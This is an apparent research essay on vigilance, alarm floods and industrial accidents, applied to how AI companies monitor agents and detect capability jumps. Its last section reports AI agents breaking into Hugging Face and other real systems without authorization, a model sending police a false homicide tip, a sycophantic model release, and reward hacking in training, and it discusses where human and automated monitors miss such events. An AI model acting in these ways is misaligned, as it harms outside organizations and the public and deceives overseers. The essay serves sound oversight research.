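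Rarity mostly makes people more reluctant to report signals. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, signals made up between 2% and 36% of events, and both hits and false alarms increased with that share. This caution is often sensible, since most things that look like a very rare event are something else. It may also help explain the vigilance decrement. After analyzing 30 studies, Craig argued in 1978 that volunteers begin by expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are.

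This suggests that monitors should see more signals than occur naturally. In several studies that *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites, people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the later test. A company could plant old transcripts of agents misbehaving, or charts with an artificial jump, among the real ones. If a monitor reviewed 500 transcripts a week and 5% were planted, they would see 25 planted cases and perhaps one real case or none. Monitors would have to report planted cases the same way as real ones and then learn the answer. Otherwise they might learn to recognize the planted cases and ignore everything else.

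### Software that is usually right

When an automated monitor reviews agents' work first, the people relying on it are watching for the monitor's mistakes, which may be even rarer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied a similar arrangement in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator had to keep a marker on target and manage the fuel while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the software failed to correct a fault, and the volunteer was supposed to step in.

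Volunteers whose software stayed equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, while those whose software alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about four in five. When the gauges were the volunteers' only task, the problem of missed failures disappeared. This suggests that people missed failures because they had other work to do and had learned that they could leave the gauges to the software, not because the gauges were hard to read.

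Real automation may fail only once during a shift. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would notice a single failure in a thirty-minute session. Among people who also had to fly the simulator and manage fuel, more noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. People who watched only the engine gauges did equally well in both periods.

Missing a failure in a system that rarely fails is usually called complacency, which some researchers think is unfair. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a person with several things to watch should look least often at the one that fails least often, and so will occasionally miss a failure without having been careless. These misses are still dangerous, but reprimands and reminders are unlikely to prevent them, because the person is already dividing their attention sensibly. If a company wants staff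 to check an automated monitor more often than its record seems to justify, it has to give them time for the checks.

A company could also test its human monitors by disabling one of the automated monitor's rules for an hour, without warning, and planting a case that the rule would normally catch. If nobody notices, the human check is contributing little. Such a test would also make the software's reliability vary, and the volunteers were most attentive when it varied.

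### Alerts that are usually wrong

False alarms and missed faults affect people's behavior differently. Researchers use "compliance" for acting when an alert sounds and "reliance" for trusting that all is well when none does. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the two kinds of error in 2007. Software that missed faults mainly reduced reliance, so people watched the raw data more closely. Software that gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more.

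In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured how much less people respond to alarms when some are false, using students who were also working on another task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About one in ten students answered every alarm or none. The rest answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, so students in the 25% group answered about a quarter of them.

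This habit, called probability matching, would lead staff handling capability alerts to miss most real accelerations. In the earlier example, only 45 of 406 flags (11%) marked a real acceleration. If staff investigated 11% of the flags, with no way to tell which were more promising, they would check about 45 and find five real accelerations. They would miss the other 40, even though the statistical rule had flagged them, and would spend 135 working days on diagnosis at three days per flag.

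Experienced staff don't always behave like this. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect in 495 alerts warning American air traffic controllers that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Often they had redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

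The controllers could check a warning against the radar within seconds, but someone who gets a flag on a capability index has no such quick check. Security analysts are in a similar position. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how they have to investigate alerts about network traffic one by one, although most turn out to be false positives. False alarms are more likely to make people less willing to check when checking is slow. A quick first test, such as rerunning the evaluation the same day, could therefore protect staff's trust in the alerts as well as save time.

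### Is skilled work different?

One objection to the clock test is that few jobs are as monotonous. The volunteers had nothing at stake, little practice and only one thing to watch, while a monitor at an AI company is a specialist who understands the material and knows why it matters.

Some laboratory evidence supports the objection. Teichner noted that performance is less likely to decline over time on complex tasks than on simple ones. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline, though the volunteers still missed many signals. But in Jerison's 1963 study, performance declined more when people watched three displays than when they watched one, and the decline began with the first signal. Practice may explain part of the difference. Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that people who had practiced a detection task for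 hundreds of trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline.

Early evidence from real jobs pointed the other way. After Mackworth's experiment, the RAF checked its records of submarine detections and found a similar rapid drop in detections during each watch. Unlike in the experiments, nobody controlled what appeared on the radar at different times in a watch, so some of the drop could have had other causes. Industrial inspectors also became less vigilant over a work period, although Broadbent notes that they must have been used to how rare the defects were.

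*Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2024), by far the largest modern study, found no decline in performance over time. It used a trial in the English screening service in which 360 specialists read the mammograms of more than a million women. As they worked through each batch, the specialists became faster and gave fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. This is strong evidence that Mackworth's curve doesn't apply to every kind of skilled watching.

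Together, the two mammogram studies suggest that rarity is the more serious problem for experts, who can stay accurate through a batch and still miss many cancers they would have caught if cancer were common. An AI company's monitors would probably do worse, because they get much less practice. English screening finds between eight and nine cancers per thousand women, so a specialist who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year sees more than 40 cancers. Someone who watches for capability jumps may see one or two a year, and may never find out for certain whether they were real.

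### Live watching and weekly reviews

The vigilance decrement develops over minutes and hours, so it matters most for staff who watch agents live. An agent may copy a password or switch off a log in one line among thousands, and that line soon scrolls out of view. The agents also set the pace, which Broadbent found can itself cause errors. People who worked at their own speed on a repetitive task began to have occasional long pauses but kept up their average output. When a machine presented the same work at the same average speed, each pause became an error because the next item arrived before the person had recovered.

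Transcript review is easier on the reader, who can stop, scroll back and take a break without missing anything. Each passage also takes a while to read, so the events come slowly, and slow events seem to cause less loss of sensitivity in some tasks. But readers' attention can still lapse, and after a hundred innocent transcripts they will need more evidence to call the next one suspicious. Half-hour sessions would be better than a whole afternoon of review, and it would be better still to have two people judge the most important transcripts without knowing each other's verdicts.

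A weekly capability review that takes twenty minutes is too short to tire the reviewer, so rarity is a bigger problem than fatigue. If there is one jump a year, 51 of 52 reviews will find nothing, which is close to the rarest condition in the luggage experiment. The comparison is loose, because the volunteers had seconds to look at cluttered pictures, while the reviewer can study a chart for as long as necessary. But the volunteers went through hundreds of displays in an hour, and the reviewer would need years to build up the same experience.

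A capability jump is easier to catch than a double jump of the clock because it lasts. Brian Shackel, a psychologist taking part in a study of sleep loss, used a similar advantage to beat Mackworth's test in 1952. io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* describes how he paced the room counting the clicks instead of watching the clock constantly, then looked to see whether the pointer was further on than it should have been. His score didn't fall even after several nights without sleep. A weekly review similarly compares the total with its expected value, so nobody has to see the moment of change.

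Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of the jumps visible on a chart, as the volunteers did with the rarest tools, and has a fresh chance to catch each jump every week. The reviewer will need an average of 1.4 reviews to catch one, which adds about three days to the delay. In the running example, weekly testing and the response took an average of eleven days, so the total becomes fourteen. That is one day less than the fifteen available before wide internal use at today's rate of progress, but five days more than the nine available if progress is three times as fast.

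But a reviewer's repeated chances to notice a jump may not be independent. A reviewer who dismisses a high score as noise in the first week has a reason to dismiss a similar score in the second. By the third week the high score looks normal, because it matches the previous two. The remedy is to compare every score with a fixed baseline, as it is for a trendline that a company redraws after every model. The reviewer should also record why they dismissed a high score, so that a colleague can check later whether the reason still holds.

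## What alarm floods did to operators in process plants

Operators in refineries and chemical plants often can't give each alarm the full attention that a reviewer can give one chart a week, because a single fault can disturb every instrument connected to it and set off hundreds of alarms. An alarm is an alert that requires a particular action from a person within a limited time. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them, and a common cutoff is more than ten alarms in ten minutes. A real capability jump would also move many measurements at once, so the record of plant accidents is a reasonable place to look for what might go wrong.

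### The explosion at Milford Haven

The best-known alarm flood happened at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, on Sunday 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that lightning from a severe electrical storm that morning started a fire in the unit that distills crude oil. Staff shut down that unit and, during the morning, all the others except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

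In the cracker, the outlet valve of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare that burns off unwanted gas. It collected in a drum meant to keep liquid out of the flare. About five hours after the trouble started, the drum overflowed into an outlet pipe that could not withstand the liquid. The pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapor, which ignited 110 meters away.

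The explosion injured 26 people (Marsh, 2020, *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*). Nobody died, probably because few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon. The explosion had disabled the flare, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they burned for two and a half days. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks.

For most of those five hours the operators treated symptoms, trying to restart a compressor that handled the cracker's gas while the blocked vessel kept filling. To find the blockage, they needed to compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out. If ten tonnes an hour go in and nothing comes out, the outlet is blocked, whatever the valve indicator shows. But no screen gave them an overview of the process, and Marsh recommends that such a display include this comparison.

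The alarms made it even harder to step back and compare. The HSE's full report of 1997 counted 275 alarms for two operators in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. That rate is 25 times the usual cutoff for a flood. The priorities were little help, because 87% of the 2,040 alarms in the control system were high-priority. If the last 275 had the same mix, about 239 of them were high-priority, and an operator who ignored the rest would still have faced one every 2.8 seconds.

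### What the flood caused and what it didn't

The alarm flood did not cause the valve to shut or the vessel to fill. With a correct valve reading, the operators would probably have found the blockage in the first hour or two, when they had fewer alarms and more time.

Years before the accident, the refinery had also changed how the drum was emptied. The original pumps sent the liquid automatically and quickly to storage tanks, while the new arrangement saved money but returned it to the process more slowly. According to the HSE, nobody had assessed what the change might lead to. With the original pumps, the drum might never have overflowed, even with the same false reading and 275 alarms. Marsh also considers corrosion an important factor, because it had weakened the pipe that broke.

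The HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. This may be the most important cause, because a shutdown would have stopped the flow into the vessel without anyone having to find the faulty valve first.

The famous alarm count covers only the last eleven minutes of an incident that lasted about five hours. By then a lot of liquid was already in the wrong place, and even a short, well-ordered list of alarms might have come too late to help. But alarms had also been arriving earlier in the day, and the longer they kept the operators busy, the less chance anyone had to ask why the same problems kept coming back. The flood made recovery much harder, though the fault itself had other causes.

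### How one fault becomes hundreds of alarms

Suppose a pump supplies cooling water to eight pieces of equipment, each with separate alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature. If the pump stops, the operator gets one alarm for the pump and 24 for the consequences. A measurement that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly. If each of the 24 goes off three times, the operator's alarm list grows to 73 lines, only one of which is for the pump.

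Each of these alarms may be sensible when only one thing has gone wrong. An engineer who sets a temperature limit is deciding what the operator should know if that piece of equipment gets too hot. The trouble comes from making hundreds of such decisions without asking how many alarms would go off together.

Control systems usually show alarms as a list with the newest at the top. If the screen has room for twenty, each alarm would disappear after 48 seconds at Milford Haven's rate. The operator mostly sees recent alarms, which tend to be the furthest from the cause. Scrolling back to the oldest alarm doesn't always reveal the cause, because a slow sensor close to the fault may pass its limit after a fast sensor further away. At Milford Haven, the original fault was probably not on the list at all, because the control system showed the valve as open, which would not set off an alarm.

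The same thing had happened fifteen years earlier at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), an accident report by the US Chemical Safety Board, quotes the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, which found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The plant had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

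### How many alarms a person can handle

The most widely used estimates come from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. It gives the chance that an operator fails to respond to a particular alarm when several go off at about the same time.

| Alarms at about the same time | Chance of no response to a given alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
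| 2 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 11–15 | 10% |
| 16–20 | 15% |
| 21–40 | 20% |
| More than 40 | 25% |

The figures for up to ten alarms are averages. Swain and Guttmann assumed that the operator deals with alarms one at a time and is more likely to neglect each successive one. The chance of neglect is 1 in 10,000 for the first alarm, 1 in 1,000 for the second and 1 in 500 for the third, and then it roughly doubles with each alarm, reaching 25% for the tenth. Multiplying the chances of responding to each alarm gives a 57% chance of responding to all ten.

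Such regular doubling suggests that the numbers rest largely on expert judgment. The handbook gives them an uncertainty factor of ten, so the 5% for ten alarms could be from 0.5% to 50%. The table's overall pattern, in which one alarm is easy and ten are much more than ten times as hard, is more trustworthy than any single figure in it.

The table is probably too optimistic for a flood like the one at Milford Haven. A 25% failure rate would leave about 69 of the 275 alarms without a response. But if an operator needs thirty seconds to read an alarm, check the instrument and decide what to do, two operators can handle only 44 alarms, or 16%, in eleven minutes. Even at ten seconds each, they would handle less than half. The handbook was also written for control rooms where each alarm was a lighted tile in a fixed place on the wall. Operators could recognize a familiar pattern at a glance, which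 is much harder with a scrolling list.

Experiments have tested only parts of the problem. Bliss and colleagues asked students to decide whether to believe an alarm, and volunteers in the vigilance experiments had to spot a signal. Neither group had to work out which of fifty true alarms pointed to the cause of the rest.

The handbook also defines failure narrowly, counting an operator as failing only if they start no action at all. An operator who promptly does the wrong thing has responded to the alarm, and other parts of the handbook deal with the mistake.

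### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Pipeline staff made that second kind of error in July 2010, when an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan. They had relatively few alarms and a whole night to think about them. Enbridge, a Canadian company, owned the pipeline and operated it from a control center in Edmonton. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs what happened.

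| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe breaks in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appear almost at once. |
| By 6:03 p.m. | Leak-detection software gives its most severe alarm. An analyst blames a vapor bubble, and the alarm clears. |
| After 8 p.m. | A new shift takes over. Its leader does not hear about the alarm. |
| July 26, 4:04 a.m. | Staff restart the pipeline and pump for about an hour, despite repeated alarms. |
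| 7:20 a.m. | They restart it again and pump for half an hour. |
| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager sees no need to send anyone to look, and agrees to a third restart. |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker telephones to report oil in a creek. |
| 11:18 a.m. | Staff close the valves on both sides of the break. |

The leak went undetected for 17 hours and 19 minutes, and closing the valves took about a minute. The two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the oil that escaped. If staff had understood the alarms before 4 a.m., about 160,000 gallons would have leaked instead of 843,000. By 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

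The vapor bubble was a reasonable first guess. When pressure in a pipeline drops too low, some of the oil turns to vapor and leaves a gap in the liquid, which operators call column separation. This produces much the same readings as a rupture. It also makes the leak-detection software unreliable, so once the analyst believed there was a bubble, the software's alarms no longer counted as evidence against it. Operators fix a bubble by pumping in more oil, but if the pipeline has ruptured, this spills more oil.

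The staff were also used to column separation, or bubbles in the pipeline. One analyst told investigators that it accounted for three of the five calls about leak alarms in a typical twelve-hour shift, while few of the people involved had ever experienced a rupture. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, said in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that 99 out of 100 such alarms are false. If that is right, the odds were 99 to 1 against a rupture when the first leak alarm appeared.

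But the staff then had hours to collect better evidence. Bubbles usually form where a pipeline climbs, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. The company had recorded only three bubbles on this pipeline in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. During the first restart, the operator pumped in about 396,000 gallons of oil an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons when staff gave up. If each of these three clues were ten times as likely with a rupture as with a bubble, and the clues were independent, two of them would bring the odds to about even and all three would make a rupture 91% likely.

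Nobody added up the clues this way. Staff explained each new reading with the theory they already had, and took the missing oil as evidence of a very large bubble. One operator suspected a leak during the first restart, and said that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking". The staff still deferred to the analyst, whose job was to assess the software's alarm but who had in effect become the team's leader, even though the analysts' own instructions left the decision to start the line with the operator.

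Enbridge required operators to shut a pipeline down if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. It introduced the rule after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when staff blamed the alarms on column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. The rule was supposed to apply even when staff did not know the cause of the readings, but they could avoid a shutdown by offering an explanation. At Marshall, the shift leader used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time for refilling the line. An operator told investigators that staff were used to exceeding the ten-minute limit, and Canada's National Energy Board also found that they had not followed approved procedures.

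The regional manager had also heard of no calls about a smell, and so doubted that there was a rupture. But people near Marshall had been calling the emergency services since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for a natural gas leak, found none and gone home, and nobody had told Enbridge. The NTSB found no sign that anyone in the control center had tried to get information from the area.

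### Alarms switched off at Pryor Trust

On January 22, 2018, gas burst out of the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma and caught fire, killing five workers in the driller's cabin. The drillers had turned off the alarms.

A drilling crew keeps gas out of a well by filling it with a heavy fluid called mud. If gas gets in anyway, it pushes mud out at the top, so the crew should see more mud coming back than they pumped in. They can then close a set of large valves on the well. At Pryor Trust, the mud was too light, and gas entered the well as the crew pulled out the drill pipe, but nobody recognized the signs in time.

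The CSB found that both the day driller and the night driller had chosen to turn off the entire alarm system. Left on, it would have sounded many unimportant alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout, which is probably why they turned it off. The system did not distinguish between drilling and other work. While a crew is pulling out pipe, mud moves between tanks for ordinary reasons, so an alarm that is useful during drilling may go off repeatedly when nothing is wrong.

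The drilling contractor, Patterson-UTI, had no alarm philosophy, a document that sets out what alarms are for and how to design them. It also had not carried out alarm rationalization, a review of every proposed alarm against such rules. Its written policy called for an alarm when the mud gained or lost five barrels, with ten as the maximum, but the actual limits were 15 barrels gained and 40 lost. For flow, the policy called for an alarm at a change of 5% in either direction, but the actual upper limit was 49%.

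The CSB concluded that the alarm system probably would not have warned the drillers even if it had been on, because most of its alarms would have had nothing to do with the gas. The crew had other ways to detect the gas, but they skipped checks in which they should have stopped work to see whether the well was flowing, and an unusual arrangement of the equipment made their readings confusing. Better alarms might have saved them. The CSB argued that rationalizing the alarms could have led the drillers to keep the system on, but that is a guess about what they would have done.

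Other rigs had the same problem. The CSB quotes a 2017 conference paper which found that modern offshore rigs produce between 6,000 and more than 50,000 alarms a week. That averages about six to fifty every ten minutes, so the busiest rigs are constantly in what plant engineers would call a flood.

### Would a capability jump look like a plant upset?

These three accidents show how alarms can fail but not how often, because investigators write long reports about alarm floods that end in explosions and rarely write about those that operators handle well.

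A capability jump would resemble a plant upset in that one cause could set off many alarms at once. If a company tracks twenty measures of capability and a new model is much better than the last, fifteen of them might pass their limits on the same day. If each diagnosis takes three working days, staff who treated the alerts as fifteen separate problems would need 45 working days, while staff who recognized the single cause would need three. The alerts would be easier to interpret than most plant alarms because they would all indicate greater capability, but only if somebody saw them together. If four teams each received three or four alerts, each team might find its own harmless explanation.

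Staff would usually have a harmless explanation available. New testing software can also raise fifteen scores at once, and probably does so more often than a real jump. Staff at an AI company could easily blame the software, as staff at Marshall blamed a vapor bubble, because it is a familiar cause that fits most of the readings and gives them a reason to distrust the instrument that produced them. Staff at Marshall needed evidence that would distinguish the harmless explanation from a real problem. For a capability score, rerunning the previous model on the new software would provide that evidence.

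But fifteen alerts in an eight-hour day is about one every half hour, far below the rate that overwhelms an operator. Capability measurements are therefore more likely to lead to a slow misreading, as at Marshall, than to the confusion at Milford Haven. A flood of alerts is more likely among the staff who watch agents at work. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each taking six actions a minute, and an automated monitor flags one action in a thousand. Staff would get sixty alerts every ten minutes on an ordinary day. If a new model changed the agents' behavior and the flagged share rose to one in a hundred, staff would get sixty a minute, more than twice the rate at Milford Haven.

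Plant operators also have the advantage of known physics. Oil that goes into a pipe has to come out, stay inside or leak, so an operator can check a doubtful alarm with simple arithmetic. The staff at Marshall missed a leak that comparing two flows could have revealed. Staff at an AI company would have no equivalent check for capability. They can account for computing power in this way, but that won't show them how much a model has learned.

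Plants also usually have a known safe state. Enbridge's staff could stop the pumps and close the valves, and everyone agreed that a closed pipeline was safer than a leaking one. AI companies are better off in some ways, because a refinery can be dangerous to stop and slow to restart, while engineers can pause a training run and later resume from the last checkpoint. But pausing the run does not undo what agents have already done. People within a company may also disagree about whether a jump in capability is an emergency, since its researchers are trying to make models more capable. The pressure to keep running could be stronger than it was at Milford Haven.

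Normal operations at an AI company also keep changing, which makes it more like a drilling rig than a refinery. According to the drilling industry's 2016 guidelines, alarm standards assume a steady process and do not suit work that changes from hour to hour. This problem seems manageable. CSB's *Status Change Summary IADC (Pryor Trust R14) C ERA* (2025) reports that the industry has since published guidance on using different alarms for different kinds of work, which the board judged better than what it had asked for. An AI company could similarly use different limits for training, testing and internal use, although someone would have to switch them each time.

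Plant operators also rehearse. Enbridge's operators practiced leaks on a simulator every year, but the simulator did not include the leak-detection software's alarms, and the operators did not train with the analysts and shift leaders. On the night of the rupture, they all had to interpret one of those alarms together without having practiced it. A rehearsal at an AI company would be more useful if it used the real alerts and involved everyone with a say in the decision, including whoever can order the training run to stop.

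## How long AI companies have taken to notice and act

AI companies have now published enough dates to show how long some of their responses took, as investigators did for the response at Marshall. Most of these cases involve agents that did something they weren't allowed to do, or a model whose behavior got worse. Only one began with a capability finding, so the cases are weak evidence of how soon a company would measure a capability jump. They are better evidence of how long staff take to notice something unexpected, work out what it is and act.

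### Fifty-five days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not authorized the break-in and did not know about it at the time. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees agents doing things they are not allowed to do. |
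| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| July 5 | Another alert leads to an investigation. OpenAI takes one affected service offline. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| July 11–13 | The breach of Hugging Face takes place. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads to a wider investigation. |
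| July 20 | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and starts containment. |
| July 23 | Staff report that all work with this family of models has stopped. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |
| July 29 | Staff find one more checkpoint from the family in use and shut it down. |

Containment began 55 days after the internal team saw the activity, and 23 days after the June alert. In June, a tool registered the activity, a rule flagged it and people looked into it, but the next two steps, diagnosis and decision, failed. One likely reason is that staff, like those at Marshall, had a harmless explanation available, in this case that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things.

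OpenAI responded quickly on July 5, taking the service offline that day and getting a rebuilt version running within hours, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of what the agents had been doing. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations off until someone had put together the evidence from May, June and July, the agents would not have been running when the breach began.

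Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only a week after the event. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

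The last alert came at about noon on July 19, and responders were removing the agents' access in the first hours of July 20. The response took roughly half a day if measured to containment, or ten days if measured until nobody was running the models.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May and June events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. But the on-call staff didn't have that hindsight, and judging them fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts they had investigated that spring and how many were harmless. If 99 in 100 were harmless, the advice of June 27 was a normal decision that happened to be wrong.

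The agents' ability surprised OpenAI, but none of the alerts came from a capability score. The incident tested how the company noticed and responded to unauthorized behavior, and it would have gone much the same way even with perfect capability tests.

### Evidence that nobody had read

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on July 23, and the company stopped all such tests that day after finding suspicious transcripts. By July 24, staff had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

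The problem went unnoticed for about three months, then took two days to find once somebody looked. The transcripts were on file all along, but Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them, and sampling often misses rare events. The search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six were part of the incidents. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have missed them all more than half the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later searched far more widely, and the number of known cases rose to four.

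Another Claude model's actions went unnoticed for almost as long. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip.

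*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, noticing again took longer than acting, since at most 19 of the 81 days passed between the discovery and the notification. The tip seems to have done little harm, but the same delay would apply if an agent did something more serious on a website nobody at the company was watching.

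### Changes with a known starting date

The time a company takes to notice a change is easiest to measure when it knows exactly when the change began, as it does after a software update. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with people. By April 27, staff had concluded that something was wrong, and they changed the model's instructions that night. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode four days after the release.

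OpenAI had a chance to catch the model's sycophancy before release, when some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the test scores and a trial with a small share of users looked good. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release.

In the summer of 2025, three software bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. The first appeared on August 5 and initially affected fewer than 1% of requests to one model. Users complained, but staff had trouble telling these complaints from the usual ones and did not start investigating until late August. A routine change on August 29 made the first bug much worse, and at its peak it affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic began releasing a fix on September 4, thirty days after the bug appeared.

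The first problem in this case was that Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting. Diagnosis was also slow because the three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so the reports did not point to one cause. A capability jump could be just as hard to diagnose if it arrived in the same week as a new tool and a new version of the testing software.

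The quickest recorded catch came in February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. For example, the model was leaving notes for "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Staff went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to do this, losing three days of training. The model must therefore have started the behavior, and staff must have noticed and acted, within about three days of the run.

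This case was easier than most because the symptom was odd enough to stand out, engineers were already watching the run, and the remedy lost them only three days of work. Anthropic had been slower a year earlier with Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it detected a tendency to reward hack only late in training.

Anthropic had less success with its training environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules a model learns from. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks. Each flag needed a human decision, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some as false positives, which kept those flawed environments in training for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

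### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

Only one of the public cases began with a capability finding. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then had to run Astra in more secure research environments and monitor all use of the model with tools, where previously they had to monitor only training and evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company was also slowing the model's release.

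OpenAI acted on what it called preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the level in question, which is much better than waiting for certainty. This response may not be typical, because the company was still recovering from the July incident. It had already paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Much of the security work was also under way before the finding. The dates show only how long OpenAI took to respond once its tests showed the ability, which Astra may have had for days or weeks by then.

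Most of the computing power that the restrictions freed went to other models. In the workloads that OpenAI analyzed, those models received 17% more in the week of Astra's 59% fall, which offset about 85% of it. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total beforehand:

**0.85 × 0.592 × Astra's amount = 0.172 × the others' amount, so the others used about 2.9 times as much as Astra.**

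The remaining 15% of the fall therefore reduced the total by only about 2%. OpenAI says the pattern fits researchers' reports that they found other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

Whether that is a problem depends on the danger. If Astra itself is dangerous because it can hack, moving work to weaker models is what the restriction should achieve. But if the danger is that the company's research as a whole is moving too fast, a restriction that leaves 98% of the computing power in use may slow it very little. Some of the displaced researchers could even be working on Astra's successor. (The week is also an imperfect guide to normal behavior, since most of the Astra training experiments just before it were tests of safety and security improvements.)

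### The delays compared

The table divides each case at the point where someone at the organization knew something was wrong. It includes the AISI incident, which took about an hour to contain after discovery.

| Case | Change to notice | Notice to first effective action | Slowest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | 2 days | Up to 2 days | Decision, before release |
| Degraded Claude answers, 2025 | About 3 weeks | 1–3 weeks | Measurement |
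| Mythos Preview training, February 2026 | Under 3 days of training | Included in the 3 days | None stands out |
| Intrusions during Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | About 3 months | Same day | Notice |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | About 5 weeks | 55 days | Diagnosis and decision |
| AISI's hacking test, July 2026 | Unknown | About 1 hour | Unknown |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Over 2 months | Under 3 weeks | Notice |
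| Astra's hacking ability, August 2026 | Unknown | Same day | Unknown |

The five weeks for Hugging Face run from April 20, the date of the earliest related activity OpenAI later found, to the first sighting in May.

Most of the long delays came before the organizations recognized the problem, while the evidence sat in a log or looked harmless. In five of the eight cases, the organization took its first effective action within about two days of recognizing the problem, less than the five and a half days that the running example allows for diagnosis, decision and action.

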